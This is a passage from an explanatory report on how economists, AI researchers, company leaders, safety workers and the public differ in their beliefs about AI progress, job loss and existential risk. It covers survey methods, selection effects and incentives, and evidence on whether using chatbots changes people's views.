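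Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. That disagreement has little effect on the result because the formula multiplies it by the square of the difference in growth between the scenarios, which economists expect to be only about one point. If they thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same disagreement would have a hundred times the effect. So Cunningham could still be right about the wider public argument, which includes people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme views in the industry.

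Their method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. The growth forecasts for those two scenarios differ little, though, so correcting for this would probably move only about 1 of the 16 points. Two people who both imagine rapid progress may also picture different machines. The written explanations suggest that those who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

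As with the adversarial collaboration on extinction, better forecasts of AI capability might therefore settle less of the argument than one would hope.

### What worries AI researchers?

Computer scientists agree less about AI's dangers than prominent spokesmen on either side suggest, and their survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

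The most common worry was malicious use, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Some related answers fell under alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer under "safety" was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". Counting every answer in these categories as a worry about existential risk would raise the total to only 12%.

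Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about the same share of researchers in universities and companies named existential risk as a concern. Company researchers were somewhat more likely to name hype (7%, against 4% elsewhere) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none mentioned the environment. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%).

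The researchers' beliefs about AGI predicted their worries better than their employer did. About half thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2%).

The open question is a poor measure of how dangerous researchers think AI is overall. They were more positive than the public, with only 9% saying the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of British adults in a 2023 survey. The same researchers also ticked harms on a list, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation, more than eight times the share who named it as their one main worry. A similar gap might exist for extinction.

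*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick three areas of concern for 2025–2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Random picks would have given each area about 12.5%, so even the leading choices reflect only a loose consensus.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability of disaster. In its 2023 survey, 1,321 people answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, giving a median probability of 5% and an average of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

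These results are compatible with UCL's 3%. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity, and that criminals will almost certainly use it for fraud, may name fraud as their main worry. Another researcher who also puts extinction at 5% may worry about it most. Asking for a probability also makes everyone consider extinction, including people who had given it little thought.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the probability question treats AI researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and that it excludes other ways of framing risk. They also note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that critics underestimate how robust the method is, partly because the group described it too briefly in the past.

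Who responds to a survey may matter more than either argument. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposed that people worried about AI were three times as likely to respond as others. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, then only about 20% of all those invited would hold that view, which is still a large minority. UCL's response rate was 7.6%, so its results could also be skewed, in either direction.

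Who is invited to take a survey also matters. AI Impacts invites people who publish at leading AI venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that this leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email.

The 2023 respondents shared some of economists' caution. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but that every *occupation* would be fully automated only by 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think about customers, laws and habits, which economists routinely consider.

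AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest edition of the survey, from 2024, and describes respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Theorists, seniority and region

Earlier surveys looked for differences within the field of AI. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups and received 170 replies. Attendees at a conference on AGI gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and attendees at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI said 2048. The most-cited AI researchers and members of a Greek AI association both said 2050. Respondents across all four groups gave an average 18% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, while the most-cited researchers gave 8%. The comparison is rough because only 29 of the most-cited researchers replied,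 but it suggests that people who attended conferences about human-level AI expected it sooner and thought catastrophe more likely.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the first AI Impacts survey in 2016, with 352 respondents. Neither seniority nor citations clearly predicted when researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task, but region did. Researchers from Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening within 30 years, while those from North America gave a 50% chance within 74 years.

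Later work gives little reason to think career stage matters much. The younger and older experts Pew surveyed were about equally optimistic about AI's effect on the country. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere, though this doesn't test the contrast between Asia and North America. The public in much of Asia is also relatively favourable to AI, so researchers may share some of the outlook of the countries they grew up in.

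A newer division may run between universities and the leading AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at the companies that AI could explosively speed up its own development. Yet 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The sample is tiny, but the question is narrower than the one in UCL's larger survey and closer to the researchers' own work, which may be why a difference appeared here and not there.

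### AI safety as a field

Few people would choose to work on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, if they thought such harm was impossible. Safety researchers are therefore likely to be more worried about AI than other AI researchers, and their agreement that it is dangerous is weaker evidence than it would be if they had entered the field at random.

Christiano's arithmetic about survey responses also applies to careers. Suppose 40% of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and they are ten times as likely as the others to go into safety work. Then 87% of new safety researchers will hold that view before the field has taught them anything. Even choosing to attend a single event can select strongly for concern about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public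 Harvard event on existential risk from AI put the probability at 50.5% on average, three times the average in the AI Impacts survey.

Safety researchers may also be more worried about AI because they know ideas that other experts don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the concern may have come first.

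Selection also works in the opposite direction. People who think frontier models could kill everyone may refuse to help build them, which would leave the remaining developers less worried on average. Economists who expect little from AI presumably seldom specialise in it, so surveys of "economists working on AI" may overstate how much economists in general expect from it.

Following students from before they choose a speciality until several years afterwards would help separate the two explanations. If future safety researchers are already much more worried at the start, selection explains most of the gap. If they begin with ordinary views and become worried as they work, then working in the field has changed their minds, through evidence or the influence of colleagues. Neither result would settle whether safety researchers are right. Epidemiologists may well have chosen their field because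 epidemics frightened them, but that is no reason to ignore their forecasts.

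## Do people with a stake in AI believe different things about it?

People with a stake in AI often believe different things about it than other people do, but their beliefs do not always serve their interests. People with a stake include those who lead, invest in or work for AI companies, those paid to reduce AI risk, and those whose jobs AI may replace.

### Company heads and investors

Company heads have an obvious reason to predict fast progress, since investors pay now for what a company might be able to do in a few years. Their public forecasts are indeed bold:

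| Who and when | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI probably before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029 | Open |
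| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years | Open until 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AGI perhaps in five to ten years | Open |
| Musk, August 2025 | AI and robots replace all jobs by 2030 | Open |

Musk called his first forecast only "increasingly likely", but it was still badly wrong. In April 2026 METR's record for software tasks was only 1.5 hours.

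LEAP's experts expected much less upheaval when Murphy and colleagues surveyed them in 2025. The median expert thought the number of US white-collar jobs would grow by 2% by 2030. That is less than the 6.8% growth the earlier trend implied, but it is hard to reconcile with unemployment of 10–20%, let alone the end of all jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The middle estimate of when, assuming this happens, was 2050. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Altman and Hassabis may mean something easier to achieve. According to a headline in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all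 humans'*, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI runs on, has already declared that AGI "has arrived".

So far the experts look too cautious about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

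The company heads' forecasts about jobs look too bold. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) quotes Altman as "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then. The same week, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned of a "real possibility" that AI will displace workers on a very large scale. The two men have much the same financial interest, so it can't explain their disagreement. Perhaps company heads are better at predicting what AI will be able to do than how soon employers will use it. But these are only a few results, and journalists probably repeat the boldest forecasts most often.

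Self-interest could lead company heads to play down AI's danger to reassure customers and regulators, or to play it up to make their products sound powerful. Some give high figures. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey said 5%, though for a narrower set of outcomes than Amodei's.

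Investors' donations are easier to observe than their beliefs. Technology executives and investors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports fast AI development and lighter regulation. By April 2026, the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives the filings). Fortune (2025) reported that the group would counter the case for regulation made by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. *The Influence Machine* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a pro-regulation group. Donations like these show which policies people want, but someone could fund either campaign while thinking AI fairly safe or very dangerous.

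### Staff of the leading companies

Employees with shares in an AI company have the same reason as its investors to expect rapid progress, and they also have a reason to think their work is harmless. LEAP found no systematic difference between industry staff and other experts, but only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result is weak evidence about staff at the companies that build frontier models.

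Suppose those 20 people expected a whole standard deviation more progress than everyone else, which would be a huge gap, while the other 56 held ordinary views. The industry average would be higher by only

20/76 × 1 ≈ 0.26

standard deviations. A single comparison with another profession of the same size would miss a gap that small more than 60% of the time. The study by Karger and colleagues has the same problem, with just 27 industry staff.

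Open letters give a better, though still rough, idea of what staff believe. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They saw a real risk of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

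By the first evening, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed the open letter, according to a count quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include lawyers and salespeople. The share who are worried is probably higher, because although some of those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, others may have missed it or feared for their careers. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

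A signature is also weak evidence of how large the signer thinks the danger is. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, says it succeeded partly because its drafters avoided spelling out the threat to human survival, so that people with very different estimates of the danger could sign.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he said the danger did not come from present models. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If Marks is right, concern is greatest among the people who probably own the most shares. But that is one manager's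 impression, and AI companies may differ. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, thought its staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake.

The anonymous interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* included seven current employees of frontier companies. All seven said that they regularly talked at work about AI improving itself, and that these conversations were encouraged. Most saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. The sample is very small, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

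Staff beliefs can also determine how a company treats a model. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees when it argued in February 2026 that its Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic asked them whether the model could easily replace entry-level researchers. They knew the model well, but their employer had an interest in the answer being no.

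### Do companies exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Many critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares them to tobacco executives, who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies distract regulators with future risks instead. The linguist Emily Bender likewise sees "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

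A frightening product may also sound powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) criticizes system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training and failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and human help behind it. The magazine suspects that such stories are free advertising. Anthropic's timing adds to the suspicion. Days after filing to sell shares to the public in June 2026, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing".

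Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic might be able to afford strict safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. Amodei replied to his critics in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he rejected the idea that the only choice is between regulation that concentrates power and the wide distribution of AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he also denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason for the public's hostility, which he blamed on a decades-old distrust of companies and governments.

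Others suspect the opposite, that companies play down the danger to avoid regulation. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Barrabi (2024), in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Meanwhile, lobbyists for IBM, Meta, Nvidia and several investors were telling Congress that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity, and that strict rules would help China. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* credits the lobbyists with getting key lawmakers to soften their warnings.

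Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, singled out that phrase as unusual, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to seem normal. American law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares to the public, so the prospectus is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

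What people say in private, or when they have something to lose by speaking, tells us more about their beliefs than their motives do. If every warning counts as advertising and every reassurance as lobbying, nothing a company says can count as sincere. Coxon, for example, gave up his job. The employees in the anonymous interviews weren't selling anything to the interviewer, and they described the same worries as routine conversation at work. I therefore expect much of the concern inside these companies to be sincere, though it may still be wrong, and marketing departments may still find it useful.

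### People paid to work on AI risk

If self-interest shapes beliefs, people who earn their living from AI safety should report high risks and short timelines to AGI, because donors give more to urgent causes. Their answers fit this prediction. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending a summit on existential security, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Conjecture (2023), an internal survey by an AI company that works on safety, got 23 responses from staff, whose median estimate of the risk was 80%.

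But selection into the field could produce the same answers. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that it affects AGI forecasts as well as risk estimates. People who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit with that name.

Another complaint, which some researchers made to Scientific American, is that AI Impacts' funding may have influenced how it framed its survey questions. The organization has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which support work on existential risk. Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

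Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that at least one survey ought to ask whether AI researchers take extinction seriously. She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting it, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people assume. Her reply answers the charge that everyone at AI Impacts is an alarmist, but not the charge that funders influence which questions get asked. Funders surely do, because they pay for surveys about the risks that worry them, whether extinction or discrimination.

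Open Philanthropy has also funded work with quite unalarming results, such as the growth forecasts in Karger and colleagues' study. Critics who want more attention for present harms have their own research programmes to fund, so suspicion about money applies to them too.

### Workers whose jobs AI may replace

Self-interest could bias workers whose jobs are exposed to AI in either direction. They might refuse to believe that AI can do their work, because the thought is unpleasant, or exaggerate the threat to win protection. A good study would therefore measure beliefs about AI's capability separately from beliefs about its risk. It would also judge exposure by the tasks in a person's occupation, because asking people whether they feel threatened only measures another belief about AI.

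Most of the available evidence doesn't show whether people with a stake in AI believe different things about it. The findings on job fears among Latin Americans and young Americans, for example, don't show how exposed the respondents' own occupations are to AI.

AI researchers are trying to automate their own work, and they don't seem to be in denial about the threat to their jobs. Loss of jobs or of human relevance came up in 6 of the 25 interviews about automated AI research, and one professor said that companies would need fewer researchers: "You become irrelevant." But many AI researchers also stand to profit from AI, so they may not resemble translators or paralegals.

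Exposed workers may also be worried because they have seen the job market get worse. Karger and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines but no strong link to whether employers had adopted the technology. Wages in highly exposed sectors have not fallen. So a young programmer who fears AI could be responding to real trouble in the job market, whether or not AI caused it.

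### Did the job change the belief?

Selection and incentives can produce exactly the same survey result. Suppose 30% of AI researchers in general believe that AI will soon automate research, compared with 60% of researchers at frontier companies. If believers are 3.5 times as likely as others to join such a company, the share among new staff is

(0.3 × 3.5) / (0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7) = 60%

before anyone has spent a day there. But the share would also be 60% if believers were no likelier to join and three in seven of the doubters changed their minds afterwards, perhaps because their shares gave them a reason to.

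Staff might also change their minds because they have better information than outsiders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that they work with unreleased models. One former frontier-company researcher told the interviewers that people inside remember the old arguments for why progress would stop, and watched those arguments fail.

Interviewees also said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies, and sceptics noted that companies answerable to investors have a reason to over-promise. But a PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Pressure on academics may therefore explain part of the gap in views between universities and companies.

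Researchers could separate selection from the effects of joining by surveying people when they receive a job offer, then again two years later, whether or not they accepted. Imagine that 50% of those who accept are believers at the start and 60% at the end, while the share among those who decline rises from 30% to 35%. Selection produced the original 20-point gap. Joining added

(60 − 50) − (35 − 30) = 5 points

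on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Comparing applicants who narrowly got an offer with those who narrowly missed one would make that assumption safer.

Researchers can't tell from this design whether the 5 points came from money or from better information, but they could check forecasts against events. If staff know something outsiders don't, their forecasts should be more accurate, whereas a financial interest in optimism would not improve accuracy. Researchers could also study people who leave, particularly those who sell their shares. In the interviews, current staff mostly thought the path to automated research was clear, while the four former frontier-company researchers had mixed views. This difference would be expected if incentives affect beliefs, but also if doubters are more likely to quit.

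LEAP could run the accuracy test, since it already pays for good forecasts and checks the results. But it would need about 140 people from the frontier companies, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between experts and the public.

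## Does using AI change what people believe about it?

People who use AI a lot expect more good from it than people who never use it, and an experiment suggests use itself causes part of the difference. This effect is hard to see in overall public opinion. American chatbot use rose by about half between 2024 and 2026, but concern about AI did not fall. However, workers who use AI heavily are more afraid of losing their jobs to it.

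### Four kinds of exposure

"Using AI" can mean having tried a chatbot, using one every day, or giving hours of skilled work to a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models at the time. Knowing how models work is another kind of exposure, which people can have without using chatbots. People learn different things from each of these. For example, someone who once asked a free chatbot for a recipe has learned little about how well the best models write software.

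Surveys often measure the first two. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily. They also found that 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. But companies sell stronger and weaker models under the same brand, so these figures don't show who uses a frontier model. The reasons people gave for using chatbots don't show this either. Among employed adults, 38% used them for work, which could range from polishing an email to designing a bridge.

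The wording of the question also affects who counts as a non-user. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in June and July 2026 how often people had used or "interacted with" AI in the past month, and only 21% said never. Many people come across AI without opening a chatbot. For example, 60% of Pew's respondents said they read the AI summaries above search results. Annenberg's non-users are therefore a smaller and probably more unusual group than Pew's.

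Data on demanding use of AI are much scarcer. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring it in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They asked American workers how many hours a week they used AI and for which of 35 tasks, but did not record which model the workers used.

### Users and non-users

Annenberg found differences between users and non-users. It classed people who had used AI up to "a few times" in the past month as light users, and those who had used it "many times" or almost every day as heavy users.

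| Expected impact of AI over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for the US overall | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Positive for medical research (spring 2026) | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
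| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are more hopeful than other people about the benefits of AI but just as worried about jobs and privacy. This may be because people can learn from using a chatbot that it explains things well, but not what the company does with their data. Even among heavy users, as many expect AI to have a negative impact on the country as expect a positive one.

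AI use explains about 3% of the variance in whether people expect a negative impact when the variance formula is applied to three groups instead of two. That is small, but party explains less than 1%.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows a larger gap. In November 2025, 66% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives thought it would make society better, compared with 19% of those who never used it. Trust in the information AI provides differed even more, at 80% and 20%.

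None of this shows that using AI changes what people believe about it, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. The British data that Stephany and Duszynski analysed can't show this either, because each survey had different respondents.

Annenberg's two surveys are weak evidence that sceptics also give up on AI. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. The share expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users, while the national figure barely changed. If disappointed users stopped using AI, the gap between the two groups would widen without anyone changing their mind. Chance could also explain much of the change, because the spring survey included only 195 non-users. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, so it could check directly whether those who started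 or stopped using AI changed their outlook.

### More use, no less concern

More Americans now use chatbots, but concern about AI has not fallen. If using AI made people more accepting of it, concern should have fallen, other things being equal. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The 2024 question asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, which includes those who tried one and gave up, so actual growth may have been larger. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. The share was 52% in June 2026, and the figures by age suggest it was about half in 2024 as well.

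This is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks. Suppose that becoming a user really lowered a person's chance of having a negative outlook by 25 points, the full gap between Annenberg's non-users and heavy users. With 16% of adults becoming users, the national figure would fall by only

0.16 × 25 = 4 points

If the true effect were 8 points, the national figure would fall by just over 1 point. Pew's survey couldn't detect a change that small, and bad news about AI could easily cancel it out. Steady concern is therefore evidence against the idea that chatbots will make the public much less worried, but it is consistent with a modest effect on the people who use them.

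The timing of the earlier rise in concern also suggests that Americans became worried about AI mostly from what they heard about it, rather than from using it. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023, when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. By 2026, 44% used it, and concern was about the same as in 2023.

Swiss acceptance of AI fell over the same period. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and another 1,500 in summer 2023 about how acceptable it would be to use AI in seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. News coverage of AI in Switzerland had roughly tripled. The study can't separate the effects of coverage from those of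 use, but it shows that acceptance of AI can fall even as a new AI product becomes popular.

**Young adults** seem to contradict the claim most directly. In NORC's November survey, 73% of adults under 30 used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally, more than in any other age group. Three months later, Gottfried and colleagues found that under-30s were also the most likely to expect harm to society. (Neither pattern holds in every survey. In NORC's, 52% of under-30s expected AI to make society worse, compared with 64% of those aged 30 to 44. Annenberg's heavy users made up 37% of under-30s and 46% of those aged 30 to 49.)

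However, a group that uses AI more can still be gloomier about it, even if using AI makes each member less gloomy. Imagine that 80% of the young and 50% of the old use AI. Among the young, 45% of users and 65% of non-users expect harm. Among the old, 25% of users and 45% of non-users do. In both groups, the share expecting harm is 20 points lower among users, yet overall 49% of the young expect harm, compared with 35% of the old. So using chatbots could make young adults less gloomy, but something else about being young in 2026 matters more than any reassurance they get from it.

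**Women** provide a better test because their use of AI rose so much relative to men's. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024, while 50% of men and 47% of women used one in 2026. The gap in use shrank from 11 points to 3, but the gap in outlook did not shrink. In 2024, men were 10 points more likely than women to expect AI to be good for the country, and in 2026 they were 11 points more likely to expect it to be good for society.

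Men still use chatbots more often than women, with 27% doing so daily compared with 20%, but that can't account for much of the difference in outlook. In Annenberg's data, heavy users are 15 points more likely than light users to be positive, so a 7-point gap in daily use would explain a difference of only about 1 point. Men and women may instead get different things out of chatbots. Pew's figures imply that, among users, about 70% of men and 53% of women think chatbots help their productivity. If women find AI less useful, they may be less enthusiastic about it even when they use it as much as men do. They may also rate chatbots as less helpful because they distrusted them from the start.

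### Giving people access

An experiment can show whether using AI changes beliefs by randomly assigning who uses it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The session took about 28 minutes.

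The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to have more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. The two groups were equally likely to expect to lose their own jobs to technology. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

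The experiment is the best evidence here that use changes risk beliefs, and the effect is large for a session of less than half an hour. But the researchers asked their questions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. Most participants had used ChatGPT before, if rarely, so the experiment tested the effect of another session rather than of first use. The researchers also did not ask what participants thought AI would be able to do in future. The vast majority of those who used ChatGPT found it useful, but they were judging it on three short tasks.

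Using ChatGPT may have changed men's views more than women's. It made men 10 points more likely to think that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and women only 1 point more likely. The sample included so few women that the difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would help explain why American women have caught up with men in using AI but are still less optimistic about it.

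Longer studies, which follow people before and after they get access, suggest that the first impression partly wears off:

- Employees of an American state transport department tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for eight weeks. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports that they rated it significantly less useful for their work afterwards, while their trust in it hardly changed.
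- Students learning to program with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, often trusted it more right after a first lesson (49% did, while 17% trusted it less). After extended use, falls in trust became more common. But *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) also found that students then agreed more strongly that its output was as good as a highly competent person's.
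- Trainee teachers took a course in which they prepared projects with AI. They became more willing to use it, according to *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, but no less anxious about it, including about losing jobs to it.

The students' answers illustrate why capability and risk need separate questions. Someone who learns that a tool writes excellent code, and also that it sometimes makes mistakes that are hard to spot, may think it more capable but be less willing to rely on it unchecked.

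These studies measure opinions of a particular tool or feelings about AI, not predictions of when AI will match human experts or how likely it is to cause a disaster. How months of use affect those predictions is still unknown.

### Using AI for the core of one's job

Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Those who used AI at work put the chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Among users, the estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours of use a week, even when the researchers compared people in the same broad occupation and demographic group.

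Fear also varied with the tasks people used AI for. Users with above-average fear were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Nearly half of the less fearful users used it for help with writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful. The researchers conclude that people who watch AI do the central part of their job learn that it could replace them, while people who use it for drafts see it as a helpful assistant.

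That is plausible, and it could reconcile these results with the British experiment, in which people used a much weaker ChatGPT for emails and reading. But workers who fear replacement may instead be using AI more to keep up. Programmers may also have more to fear than other people in their broad occupational group, whether or not they use AI. Workers in the occupations most exposed to AI gave themselves a higher chance of losing their jobs (21%) than workers in less exposed ones (16%), which suggests that fear is related to a person's occupation as well as their experience.

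*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* also found greater fear among long-time users. People who had used AI for six years or more were more afraid of machines revolting than those who had used it for a year or less, though they felt less discomfort with technology in general. The long-time users started well before ChatGPT, so they may be unusual.

Experience with AI does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job advertisements or layoffs in exposed occupations, and concluded that the fears "are not borne out". That conclusion is premature for the workers surveyed in March 2026, because their two-year forecasts run until 2028.

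### Knowing how AI works

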